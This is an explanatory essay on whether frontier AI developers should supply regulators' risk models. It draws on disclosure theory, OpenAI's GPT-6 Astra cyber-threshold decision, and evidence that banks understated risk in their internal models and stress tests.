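# Should developers be the main source of regulators' risk models for frontier AI?

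## What a regulator's risk model is, and why firms often supply it

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments have begun to regulate them, and a regulator needs to know what harm a model could do, how the harm would come about and how likely it is. Regulators learn most of this from the developers. Older industries work similarly. Banks estimate their own losses, drug companies run the trials of their own drugs, and aircraft makers assess the hazards of their own aircraft. This arrangement is attractive because the maker knows the product best. But the maker also sells the product, so it may leave out a business-threatening risk, meaning one that, if acknowledged, would reduce its sales, delay a launch or force it to change how it earns money.

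### One risk model, from the danger to the release

A risk model is an account of which harms could occur, by what route, how likely and how severe they are, and what would prevent them. A threat assessment is a conclusion, drawn by applying a risk model, about how dangerous one product is. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, say risk modeling should include both scenario building, which traces the steps from a source of danger to a harm, and risk estimation, which assigns a likelihood and a severity to those steps. Practice in AI is often looser. For example, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) quotes a definition that requires only the pathways, without numbers.

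Touzet and colleagues use an event tree, a diagram that starts from one event and branches at each yes-or-no question that follows, to show how someone could use an AI model to attack the computer systems a country depends on. In their example, a developer releases, without sufficient safeguards, a model that can create highly convincing phishing schemes (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or access). The branches depend on whether criminals adapt the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new method and, if they don't, whether the attack compromises critical national infrastructure. The outcomes range from minor disruption to a widespread power failure. With made-up probabilities of 0.5 that criminals adapt the model, 0.2 that the defences fail and 0.1 that the attack then compromises critical infrastructure, the worst branch has a probability of 0.01.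 A firm could understate this risk by halving one of those figures, or omit it by never drawing the tree, in which case nobody outside the firm would have a figure to dispute.

OpenAI went through a decision of this kind in 2026 with its model GPT-6 Astra. The company's safety framework is a published policy that names the dangers it tests for, the thresholds that trigger action and the safeguards it promises. Under it, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. In August OpenAI reported that its preliminary tests could not rule this level out. It had paused a large training run, which it restarted on 28 August after putting new safety and security requirements in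 place. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, added automatic classifiers to screen for abuse, and set up later detection of misuse that gets past both. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) also lists stricter isolation and the encryption of checkpoints, the saved copies of a model. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, OpenAI limited the model at launch to defensive work such as secure code review and blocked the creation of exploits for the time being.

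So OpenAI identified the danger, wrote the threshold, ran the preliminary tests, chose the safeguards and decided that they were enough. It also published much of this, including an unwelcome rating of its own product, which counts against the idea that firms never disclose awkward information. But the threshold covers only the part of the tree that concerns what the model can do. It doesn't cover how many people would try to misuse the model, what defences they would meet or how much damage would follow. Touzet and colleagues insist that capability scores are inputs to a risk model and cannot replace its result.

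### Four points at which a regulator can depend on a firm

Epistemic dependence is a regulator's reliance on someone else's knowledge that it cannot check for itself. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists the usual stages of risk management as planning (which includes setting the criteria for acceptable risk), identification, analysis, evaluation against those criteria, and mitigation. Across these stages, a regulator can depend on a firm for the list of risks, the method, the data, and the judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

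Whoever lists the risks decides what everyone afterwards will look at. Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, focuses on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". The company gives reasons for its choice, and a short list may well be right, since nobody can model everything a general-purpose system might do, but the company still decided which risks to include.

The method covers the routes to harm a firm considers, the tests it runs and the inferences it draws from them. A reviewer can accept the evidence and still find fault with the method. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's report on AI systems that take over AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) raises no issue with how Anthropic presented the available evidence, but objects that the argument overlooks the possibility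 that AI speeds up research substantially before it automates research fully. An agency that had accepted the method and audited only the figures would have missed this gap.

Regulators' most familiar dependence on developers is for data. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, list what developers could report to governments: current and planned training runs, safety test results, incidents and near misses, dangerous capabilities, and cases where internal procedures failed or nobody followed them. They compare AI with aviation, where regulators may make sweeping inspections of new technology, and with finance, where supervisors have privileged access to new products. They argue that without comparable information, policymakers cannot assess a system's risks independently. Publication by developers only partly fills this gap. *Anthropic's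 RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, welcomes Anthropic's Risk Reports for their transparency but notes that they still rest largely on self-reporting.

Somebody must then decide how much risk is too much, and knowing more about the model does not answer that question. A developer may be the best judge of whether its safeguards stop 99 attacks in 100, but that would not give it special standing to say whether the public should accept the one that succeeds. For this reason, Touzet and colleagues leave the decision about how much risk to tolerate to democratic deliberation.

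A regulator can depend on firms at some of these points and handle the others itself. For example, under rules that the US Department of Agriculture issued in 1996, each meat plant identifies its own hazards, picks the points in its process where it can control them and sets the limits at those points. The department may inspect the records and take its own samples, and it added its own limits for E. coli and Salmonella. The list of hazards and the method came mostly from the firm, while the government gathered some of the data and made some of the judgements itself. In 2001, however, a federal appeals court held that the Salmonella limits exceeded the department's authority.

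### The case for reliance and the case against

The meat rules are an example of what Coglianese and Lazer (2003) call management-based regulation, which requires firms to plan for a public goal but leaves the content of the plan largely to them. *Management-Based Regulation* argues that firms usually have the most information about the risks of their operations and how to control them, so their measures may cost less and work better than ones an agency would devise. It adds that managers are more likely to find rules reasonable when they wrote them, and that a small agency can oversee more activity this way.

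On this account, the right form of regulation depends on the sector. If a regulator can cheaply measure the harm that comes out of a factory, it should set a limit and let firms choose how to meet it. If the firms in a sector are much alike and their technology is stable, it can prescribe the equipment. Planning by firms is most justified where neither is true, and frontier AI looks like such a sector. The technology changes within months, and regulators can't measure the harm from a catastrophe that has not yet happened. Developers also see a model's abilities during training, before any outsider has access. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) stressed that those abilities can arrive without warning. Developers also employ the people who understand the systems, so far as anyone does.

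There is some evidence that compulsory planning changes what firms do. A Massachusetts law required heavy users of toxic chemicals to draw up plans for using less, but not to carry them out. In a survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. That figure is self-reported and includes facilities that carried out only a few of their projects. A more important limitation is that the state designed the law to identify changes that made economic sense for the firm, so the survey is weak evidence of what firms do with findings that only cost them money.

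Coglianese and Lazer also make the case against relying on those findings. If a firm's planning turns up a measure that is good for the public but expensive for the firm, the firm has an incentive to hide it. It may also prefer not to look for such measures. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that a study of its plant will reveal a saving of $1 million. The study is worth $100,000 to the firm, so the firm will do it if it costs less than that. Now add a 10% chance that the study reveals a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator will then force the firm to spend $2 million on it. The expected value of the study falls to minus $100,000, so the regulator's power to act on the results deters the firm from doing the study. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that an agency that enforces plans must at least also impose requirements on the planning, so that it can see what the firm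 examined.

That remedy requires an agency that can judge what it sees. Coglianese and Lazer ask for a planning process open enough for the regulator to evaluate the data independently, and for a regulator with the expertise to tell whether the plan fits the data and the means to check that the firm carries it out. The government had meat inspectors in every plant, but a 2002 report by the General Accounting Office, the audit office of the US Congress, found that they typically lacked the expertise in microbial contamination and plan evaluation that the new system demanded. They had previously inspected carcasses by sight and smell. The report doesn't show that reliance on firms caused this lack of expertise. It is still reasonable to worry that reliance has this effect, because an agency that only reads other people's assessments gives its staff little practice in making them and has a weak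 case for the budget to hire people who can. Over time, its past reliance may keep it dependent on firms.

For frontier AI, Ziosi and colleagues report that there is no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks, and that developers' practices often fit poorly with established risk management. Without an agreed method, a government can hardly prescribe one, which favours leaving the choice to firms, but it also has no accepted standard for judging their work.

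People who accept most of these points still disagree about what to do. Some would let developers lead, with each company writing its own framework and publishing its own reports. Few serious proposals rely on this alone. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues, a group that included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, called self-regulation an important first step but thought it unlikely to suffice. They also wanted standards, enforcement, and a way for regulators to see into development. A middle position has developers assess the risks and others verify the result. California's "trust but verify" approach is one example. Another is an option sketched by Touzet and colleagues, in which developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the output with limits set in advance. Others would have the government set the list of risks and test the AI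 models itself, as bank supervisors do when they project a bank's losses with their own models. This would reduce regulators' dependence on developers the most, but it would also require the most state capacity. An agency that ran its own tests would need at least the secure systems, technical competence, legal authority and independence that Kolt and colleagues say any agency needs to receive developers' reports. They say governments have yet to develop this combination.

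### Why silence can pay

Two 1981 papers suggest that the worry about omission is overdone. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a box that can hold 100 apples. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the label says that there are at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. If there is no label, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for what he calls a persuasion game, such as one between a regulated firm and its regulator. The firm discloses everything because the regulator would assume the worst about anything it withheld.

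This result would let a regulator rely on firms' own lists and treat every gap as an admission, but only under several conditions. Buyers must be able to verify what the seller states. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A developer's statement that its safeguards are adequate is closer to the doctor's claim. Buyers must also know that the seller has the information. Milgrom's version requires a decision-maker who can detect that someone is withholding information.

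Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) examines managers' reluctance to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. In his model, as summarised in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), a manager may have no evidence and cannot prove having none, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news. A regulator in the investor's place would need to know whether a firm that reports no test results ever ran the test.

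For example, suppose the harm from a product is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The firm has tested for it with probability q, and a test reveals the harm exactly. The firm cannot lie but can keep quiet, and it wants the regulator's estimate of the harm to be as low as possible. It will therefore report results below some cutoff t and hide those above it. The regulator knows all this but cannot tell whether a silent firm has tested.

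A silent firm is one of two kinds. With probability 1 − q it never tested, and the average harm is then 1/2. With probability q(1 − t) it tested and found something above the cutoff, where the average harm is (1 + t)/2. Weighting the two gives the regulator's estimate after silence:

(1 − qt²) / (2(1 − qt))

A firm whose result lies exactly at the cutoff gains nothing either way, so t must equal this estimate. *The Kind of Silence* (2022) derives the general form of this condition under the name of the Dye equation. In the example it reduces to qt² − 2t + 1 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is

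t = (1 − √(1 − q)) / q

| Chance q that the firm has tested | Cutoff t (also the regulator's estimate after silence) | Share of results the firm hides | Chance that a silent firm is hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 41% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 24% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 9% | 90% |
| 1 | 1 | none | no firm gains by silence |

When the regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that the firm has tested, the firm hides the worst 41% of results. Those results have an average harm of 0.79, but the regulator sees only silence and estimates the harm at 0.59. Firms that never tested are hurt too, because the regulator raises its estimate of their harm from 0.5 to the same 0.59. As testing becomes more likely, the regulator infers more harm from silence. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) states the general point that silence is more likely to mean concealment when the sender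 is more likely to have information.

Encouraging firms to test works more slowly than the third column suggests, because as testing spreads, firms hide a smaller share of their results but have more results to hide. The proportion of all firms hiding a bad result is 21% when q is 0.5, rises to 25% when q is 0.75, and is still 22% when q is 0.9. More testing therefore does little about concealment until nearly all firms test. A regulator that can establish whether a particular test took place, for instance from a compulsory register of tests, does much better, because it is then in the same position as Grossman's buyers, who know that the seller has counted. The example also treats q as fixed, although firms can choose not to test, as the firm that declined to study its own plant did.

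Competition gives firms a reason to withhold warnings, apart from any concern about regulators. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that has verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. A public warning lets defenders prepare, but it also suggests to a rival that the laboratory has made progress, and the rival may speed up. A laboratory with a more valuable lead loses more when that happens, so in the model the most advanced laboratories withhold warnings most often, and theirs are the warnings a regulator would most want. Adding a confidential channel alongside public warnings sharply reduces how much each public warning makes rivals speed up, which supports private reporting to an agency. These results describe an idealised race, and Ding points out that public records cannot settle whether Anthropic's April 2026 warning about the hacking ability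 of its model Claude Mythos Preview changed OpenAI's release schedule. Confidentiality also does not stop a firm from hiding a bad result from the agency itself.

All of these models also assume that the regulator already knows which risk to ask about. Grossman's buyers can see the box and know that it may hold apples. The regulator in the worked example knows which harm is in question and is waiting for a number. If nobody at the agency has thought of a risk, the agency has no estimate to raise when a firm's report leaves that risk out, and it learns nothing from the omission. Scepticism about silence can therefore protect a regulator from a firm that withholds data on a known risk, but not from a risk that is missing from a list the firm wrote.

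### Telling interest from ignorance

A gap in a firm's risk model proves little by itself. The firm may not have known of the risk, or it may have legitimately left it out because another law covers it or the document concerns something else. METR's objection to Anthropic's argument is compatible with an oversight, an honest difference of opinion or self-interest, and it doesn't establish which. Three signs help show that an omission reflects the firm's interest.

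One sign that self-interest is a more likely explanation than ignorance is that companies that would lose heavily by admitting a risk leave it out, while those that would lose little include it. Ignorance alone gives no reason to expect omissions to vary with the money at stake. The comparison needs a fair number of firms, and it can mislead because firms with a lot at stake tend to differ in other ways too. Their products may be newer, for example, or their lawyers more cautious. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, the comparison will seldom be conclusive on its own.

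Within a single firm, one way to explain why a risk was left out is to compare it with a similar risk that the firm does cover and that burdens it less. Suppose a developer models in detail how outsiders might misuse its system, but doesn't cover the same misuse by its own staff during internal use, meaning use inside the company, including before any public release. The two risks would take much the same skills and tests to assess, but the second might oblige the company to slow its own research. Lack of skill is then a poor explanation for the omission, and being out of scope is a good one only if the firm can point to a rule that draws the line there and that it did not write itself. Much depends on whether the two risks really are comparable, and the firm will usually have an argument that they are not.

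The strongest sign is an internal document showing that the firm knew of the risk. It rules out ignorance as an explanation, but not scope, since a firm can know of a risk and properly deal with it elsewhere. Such documents mostly come out through lawsuits, investigations and employees who speak out, often after the harm has occurred, so their absence in a given case means little. It means least when the firm deliberately avoided running the relevant test, because its files then contain no result to find.

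## Banks that estimate their own losses

Banks have given their supervisors estimates of their own risk for decades, and economists have compared many of those estimates with what happened afterwards. The estimates help determine how much capital a bank needs. Capital is the funding a bank gets from its shareholders, and it absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Supervisors let banks set their capital using internal models, which are the banks' own statistical models of their losses. If the model estimates lower losses, the bank can lend more on the same amount of shareholders' money.

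### From a default probability to a capital requirement

Under the Basel II rules, which took effect in Germany in 2007, the calculation for a business loan starts with four quantities. The default probability (PD) is the chance that the borrower fails to pay within the next year. The loss given default (LGD) is the share of the loan that the bank then loses. The exposure at default is the amount the borrower will owe when it defaults, and the maturity is the time left on the loan. In the simpler version, the bank estimates only the default probability, and the rules supply standard values for the rest. In the advanced version, the bank estimates all four.

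The bank then puts these numbers into a formula that it cannot alter:

capital per euro lent = 1.06 × LGD × [N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD] × M

N is the cumulative normal distribution and G is its inverse. R measures how closely borrowers' fortunes move together, and M is an adjustment for maturity. The rules set both R and M from the other inputs. The term beginning with N is the share of such borrowers that would default in a year so bad that it should come only once in a thousand years. The formula subtracts the defaults of an average year, because a bank should cover those from its interest income and provisions.

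*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) gives the resulting requirement for default probabilities of 0.38% and 0.49%. The steps below use the standard values of 45% for loss given default and two and a half years for maturity.

| Step | PD of 0.38% | PD of 0.49% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of borrowers defaulting in the very bad year | 8.3% | 9.7% |
| After subtracting an average year's defaults | 7.9% | 9.2% |
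| Multiplied by the loss given default | 3.58% | 4.13% |
| Adjusted for maturity | 4.90% | 5.52% |
| Multiplied by 1.06: capital per 100 lent | 5.19 | 5.85 |

On €10 billion of such loans, the lower estimate reduces the requirement from €585 million to €519 million. The bank can instead keep the €585 million and lend about €1.3 billion more. It is hard to check which estimate is right, because among 1,000 such borrowers the lower estimate implies about four defaults a year and the higher about five, and chance alone will often move the count by two.

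### Why supervisors allowed it

The first Basel agreement, in 1988, sorted loans into a few broad classes and set a fixed capital requirement for each. For nearly every company loan, banks had to hold capital equal to 8% of the amount lent, whether the borrower was solid or close to failure. Since weaker companies pay more interest, this gave banks an incentive to choose riskier borrowers within a class. Basing the requirement on each loan's risk would remove that incentive, but somebody had to measure the risk, and banks were already grading their borrowers. Supervisors also hoped that risk-based rules would encourage banks to manage risk better.

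Regulators required checks on the banks' models. In Germany, a bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years, and the supervisor examined the model before approving it. The bank then had to validate the model every year and correct it if its estimates didn't match actual defaults. However, Behn and colleagues report that many banks run more than 100 models with thousands of parameters.

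The bank supplies the data and much of the method. The Basel Committee, a forum of central banks and supervisors, decides which risks count, writes the formula and sets the level of safety, and the national supervisor approves the bank's model. A bank has much less freedom than OpenAI had with GPT-6 Astra, for which the company chose which danger to test for, the threshold and the tests. Banks still found ways to understate their risks.

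### Different estimates for the same borrower

The way Germany introduced the new approach made it easy to study. Of the 1,603 German banks in Behn and colleagues' data, 45 adopted internal models and moved their loans over in stages as supervisors approved each model. So for several years, the same bank had some loans whose capital requirement depended on its default estimates and others for which it made estimates but faced the standard requirement. Some companies borrowed from two of these banks, with one loan under each set of rules. Both banks were estimating the chance that the company would default within a year, so their estimates should have been close.

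Banks' estimates of default probability for the same company in the same year were 22 to 29% lower when they determined capital requirements. Companies defaulted more often than these lower estimates implied in every year from 2008 to 2012. The recession probably doesn't explain this, because the estimates that had no effect on capital were about right or slightly too high over the same period. The gap between estimated and actual defaults was widest among the loans that banks rated safest, where the average reported default probability was 0.06% and the actual default rate was 0.53%. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital requirement on the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

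Two of the three signs of self-interest are present here. First, the bias was larger where more money was at stake. Banks with little capital to spare gave lower estimates for the same borrower than banks with plenty, and so did banks that depended more on lending for their income. Second, the same banks produced reasonable estimates for loans where the estimates did not affect how much capital they had to hold, so lack of skill is a poor explanation for the bias.

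Whether the banks knowingly understated their risk is harder to establish. Behn and colleagues point to interest rates, which averaged 8.8% on the loans under internal models and 7.9% on the others. The banks were apparently charging for a risk that they did not report. But the researchers had to infer those rates from repayments and company accounts for a small part of the sample. They also discuss a more innocent explanation, the winner's curse. If several banks compete for a borrower, the one with the most optimistic model can offer the best terms and wins the loan, so banks end up with the loans whose risk they have underestimated. The bias was concentrated in new loans, as this explanation would predict. But the winner's curse doesn't easily explain why banks short of capital were more optimistic about the same company. Behn and colleagues think the most natural reading is that banks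 used their discretion deliberately, though they don't rule out the winner's curse.

Supervisors understandably missed the pattern, because they examined hundreds of models one at a time, with few defaults in each, and did not see the interest rates. The researchers could pool all the banks' loans and look back over five years.

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared the risk estimates that different banks reported at the same time for the same syndicated loans, which are loans shared by several banks. Their data cover 15 large US banks and almost 15,000 loans between 2010 and 2013. On average, one bank's default probabilities were 25% below the median for the same loans and another's were 69% above it. Banks with lower capital ratios tended to report lower risk. Across whole portfolios, the gap in default probability between low-capital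 and high-capital banks reached about one percentage point, which could change the capital requirement for a typical loan by as much as a third.

Plosser and Santos followed each bank over time and found that its risk estimates fell relative to its peers' when its own capital ratio fell. The pattern therefore can't be explained just by some bankers being optimists who choose both low capital and low estimates. The effect was smaller for loans to listed companies, where outsiders know more and banks have less room for judgement. Low-capital banks' default estimates also explained less of the interest they charged, so these banks seem to have set their prices using information they left out of their reports.

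This study does not compare the estimates with actual defaults, so it cannot show which bank was right. Some of the banks were also still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet determine their required capital. The two studies differ on which loans have the most bias. Behn and colleagues find it among the safest borrowers, and Plosser and Santos among riskier ones. Both attribute their result to the Basel formula, in which required capital rises steeply at low default probabilities and then more slowly. A small cut to the estimated default probability therefore saves the most capital on a safe loan, but a bank needs a larger cut to save the same amount on a risky one. Because the formula can explain opposite results, neither result gives that explanation much support. The link between bias and scarce capital is better evidence, because both studies found it, in different countries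 and with different methods.

### Trading losses and the London Whale

Value at risk is the usual measure of risk for the shares, bonds and derivatives that a bank trades. At the 99% level, it is the loss that the bank should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. Outsiders can test this figure sooner than a default probability, because trading produces a gain or loss every day.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted how often large American, Canadian and European banks had breaches, meaning losses greater than the value at risk they had reported. An accurate bank should have breaches on 1% of the roughly 63 trading days in a quarter, or 0.63 a quarter. The average was 0.54 across 497 quarterly observations from 2002 to 2013, but it was 0.09 before the financial crisis and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009. When a bank's equity capital was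 one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more breaches during that quarter. Greater risk-taking alone would not produce this result, because a bank that takes more risk should also report a higher value at risk.

Supervisors do penalise breaches, but the penalty is weaker than it looks. A bank's requirement for trading risk is a multiple of its reported value at risk, and the multiple rises from three to four as the number of breaches in a year goes from four to ten. Suppose that daily results follow a normal distribution and a bank reports only 75% of its true value at risk. It should then have about ten breaches in 250 trading days, enough for the highest multiple. Its requirement becomes 4 × 0.75 = 3 times its true value at risk, the same as an honest bank's, and before the penalty it held a quarter less. This calculation leaves out the burden of closer supervision,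 which Begley and colleagues think is considerable. They find that banks just past four breaches, which already bear much of that burden, had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below that threshold. Poor models could also explain the extra breaches, but there is no obvious reason for model quality to drop sharply at exactly that number.

A bank can lower its estimated losses without falsifying anything. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova collected data on how banks calculate value at risk, including which simulation method they choose and how much past data they use, and found that banks with low equity capital chose less conservative methods. Each choice may be defensible by itself, so a supervisor who reviews one bank's model will often find nothing definite to object to.

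These studies infer motives from patterns across many banks, but for JPMorgan Chase there are internal documents, which the US Senate's investigations subcommittee obtained for its 2013 report on the "London Whale". The nickname referred to Bruno Iksil, a trader whose positions in credit derivatives were large enough to move the market. He worked in the office that invested the bank's spare deposits. In January 2012 that office exceeded its limit for value at risk and pushed the whole bank over the bank's limit for several days. At the end of the month the bank switched the office to a new model, which relied partly on staff entering data into spreadsheets by hand. The office's reported value at risk fell from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach, and the traders kept adding to their positions. The bank abandoned the model in May. Begley and colleagues put the eventual trading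 loss at about $6.2 billion.

According to the Senate report, another of the bank's risk measures had projected early in 2012 that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, and people in the office dismissed the result. The strongest sign of self-interest would be a document showing that the firm knew of the risk. This projection comes close, although staff may sincerely have thought it absurd. The bank had also set the limits itself, and it had notified its supervisor of the breach and the new model. The supervisor did not pursue the matter at the time. The case is therefore better evidence of how people inside a firm treat an inconvenient measurement than of a plan to deceive a supervisor.

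### Stress tests that banks run themselves

A stress test projects a bank's losses in an imagined recession. In the United States, the Federal Reserve makes the projections with its own models. In the European Union, the European Banking Authority publishes the scenario and the methodology, and each bank projects its own losses over three years. Supervisors question the projections and compare them with their own model before they publish the results. The results help set each bank's capital requirement for the following year.

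In *Modeling Your Stress Away*, Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018) studied how projected loan losses changed between the 2014 and 2016 tests. The change could come from the scenario, the loans a bank held or the bank's model. To separate these, they used published results to estimate how each bank's projected losses responded to growth, inflation and unemployment in each test. They could then estimate what a bank's 2014 model would have projected under the 2016 scenario.

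Model changes reduced projected losses most at the banks where the new scenario would have raised them most. The economists' own summary, *How EU banks modelled their stress away in the 2016 EBA stress tests*, estimates that total projected loan losses would have been about 28% higher if the banks had kept their 2014 models. For the ten banks that gained most, the reduction averaged 15% of core capital.

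Banks are supposed to improve their models, so a change is not suspicious in itself. But overall accuracy stayed about the same between the tests. Accuracy tended to improve at banks with thin capital buffers, which supervisors seem to have watched more closely, and to worsen at better-capitalized ones. The banks that changed their models most had started with more accurate ones. Investors' reactions also suggest that the loans had not become safer. Where model changes had reduced projected losses, share prices rose after publication, but so did the cost of insuring against the bank's default. Both increases make sense if investors expected the bank to pay out more to shareholders and keep less capital.

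Niepmann and Stebunovs did not have the banks' actual models, so their estimate of 28% depends on a reconstruction. It also covers only one pair of tests. In a presentation of the paper, they cite earlier work by Philippon, Pessarossi and Camara, which applied a similar method to the 2011 and 2014 tests and concluded that those tests were informative and unbiased. Tests that banks run themselves can evidently produce useful results. The risk of bias grows when a bank already knows how its old model performs and sees that a new scenario will make its results worse.

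### Why this is evidence about understatement

In all of these studies, regulators had already decided which risk the banks had to estimate. A German bank with an approved model could report a default probability that was too low, but it could not leave default out of its report. The bias came to light because every bank had to give a number for the same defined event, so researchers could compare the numbers with one another or with later losses. If banks had chosen which risks to report, many of those numbers would not exist.

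The banking evidence therefore supports a firm conclusion about what happens when companies supply the method and the data, but a weaker one about what they would do if they also listed the risks. They would have the same motive, and leaving a risk out would be harder to detect afterwards. But an omission may also be harder to defend inside a company than a favourable parameter, and these studies cannot show how often that would prevent omissions.

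Regulators themselves left a notable risk, concentrated lending, out of the capital formula. The capital required for a loan does not depend on the bank's other loans, so it is the same whether the bank spreads its lending widely or puts nearly all of it into one industry. The Basel Committee knowingly chose this approach because it thought the alternative too complex for most banks and supervisors. A list of risks can therefore be incomplete even when regulators, rather than firms, draw it up.

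### The defence of internal models, and the limits on them

Banks' models contain real information. Behn and colleagues found that the models supervisors had approved were better at predicting which borrowers would default than the models still waiting for approval. A model can rank borrowers well and still underestimate the risk of every one, so a regulator that discards it because of the bias also loses the ranking. Some differences between banks' estimates are also legitimate. One bank may recover more from a bankrupt borrower than another, for instance because it has more experience in that industry, and its loss given default should then be lower. For this reason Plosser and Santos concentrated on default probabilities, which should not depend on the lender. Returning to flat charges would also once again reward banks for choosing the riskiest borrowers in each class.

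In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on a compromise called the output floor. Banks may keep their models, but their total risk-weighted assets, the basis for capital requirements, cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standard rules would give. If the standard rules require 8 in capital per 100 lent, the floor is 5.8. A bank that made only loans like those in the worked example would have to hold 5.8 instead of the 5.19 its model produced, and cutting its estimates further would not lower that requirement. The floor is close to the 5.85 that the higher default probability would require.

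The floor limits how much a bank can gain from low estimates, but it works less well for riskier loans. In one group of German loans, with reported default probabilities between 0.4% and 1.1%, the banks' estimates implied capital of 6.7 per 100, while actual defaults implied 9.4. Both figures are above the floor of 5.8, so a bank with only such loans could understate its risk by that much without the floor raising its capital requirement. The floor also applies to the bank as a whole, so cautious estimates in one part of the business can offset optimistic ones elsewhere.

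The European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, tried to correct the models themselves. Between 2016 and 2021, its Targeted Review of Internal Models carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks and found thousands of shortcomings. The central bank's resulting decisions added about €275 billion to the banks' risk-weighted assets, an increase of roughly 12%. This shows that a supervisor with legal access and enough specialists can find errors that earlier approvals had missed. The review took about five years, even though the industry had a common formula and long records of past losses. The central bank now examines models as part of its ordinary supervision.

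By mid-2026 the main jurisdictions had taken different approaches to the floor. The EU has applied it since January 2025, with a longer transition than the Basel timetable, as Mondaq's *Splintering of the international capital framework* explains. Britain published its final rules in January 2026. According to Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel 3* (2026), most of them take effect on 1 January 2027, but banks may keep their existing models for trading risk for another year so that Britain can align with the American rules if it chooses.

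The United States had pressed for the floor in international negotiations, but in March 2026 its regulators proposed rules without a general one. *US blows the floors off Basel III*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, reports that the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr criticised the proposal's "downward deviations" from the agreed standard, while his colleague Michelle Bowman rejected "blind adherence" to it. CEPS (2026), a Brussels research institute, points out that the proposal would also remove most internal models for credit and operational risk and keep them mainly for trading, so a floor would have much less to restrain. Dropping it therefore does not amount to greater trust in banks' estimates. CEPS argues that Europe, which still relies on such models, should not treat the American plan as a reason to weaken its own floor. It adds that the reforms raise capital needs only slightly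 across the sector, and that there is no evidence that capital requirements hold back lending by euro area banks.

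## Stress tests in which the supervisor builds the model

In a supervisory stress test, the supervisor runs its own models, so firms cannot lower their capital requirements by choosing a favourable method. American regulators have tied capital requirements to such tests twice, first for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac before the 2008 financial crisis, and then for large banks, which they have tested since 2009. The mortgage test failed badly, even though the companies had not written it.

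### How Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders or guarantee them, so they bear the loss when borrowers default. In 1992 Congress created a regulator for them, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and told it to base a capital requirement on a stress test. The agency took almost ten years to write the test, which came into force in 2002. Three prominent economists, in a paper for a Fannie Mae series, concluded that the risk of insolvency for companies meeting the requirement was "effectively zero". Both companies reported capital above the requirement in all 24 quarters that it was in force. By mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American home loans. That September the government declared them insolvent and took control, and the Treasury eventually put $187.5 billion into them.

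Frame, Gerardi and Willen, in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of the companies' business. The test measured whether each company's capital would stay above zero through ten years of bad conditions. OFHEO first estimated how the chance of default depended on factors such as a loan's age, its size relative to the home's value, and the likelihood that the borrower owed more than the home was worth. It then adjusted the model to fit the worst regional losses it had identified, on mortgages made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984. Every quarter it ran the companies' current loans through the model, once with rising interest rates and once with falling ones. It took the worse result and added 30% for management and operational failures.

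Congress specified the interest-rate scenarios and how to pick the regional benchmark. OFHEO built the method, and the law made the result a requirement. The companies supplied only the data.

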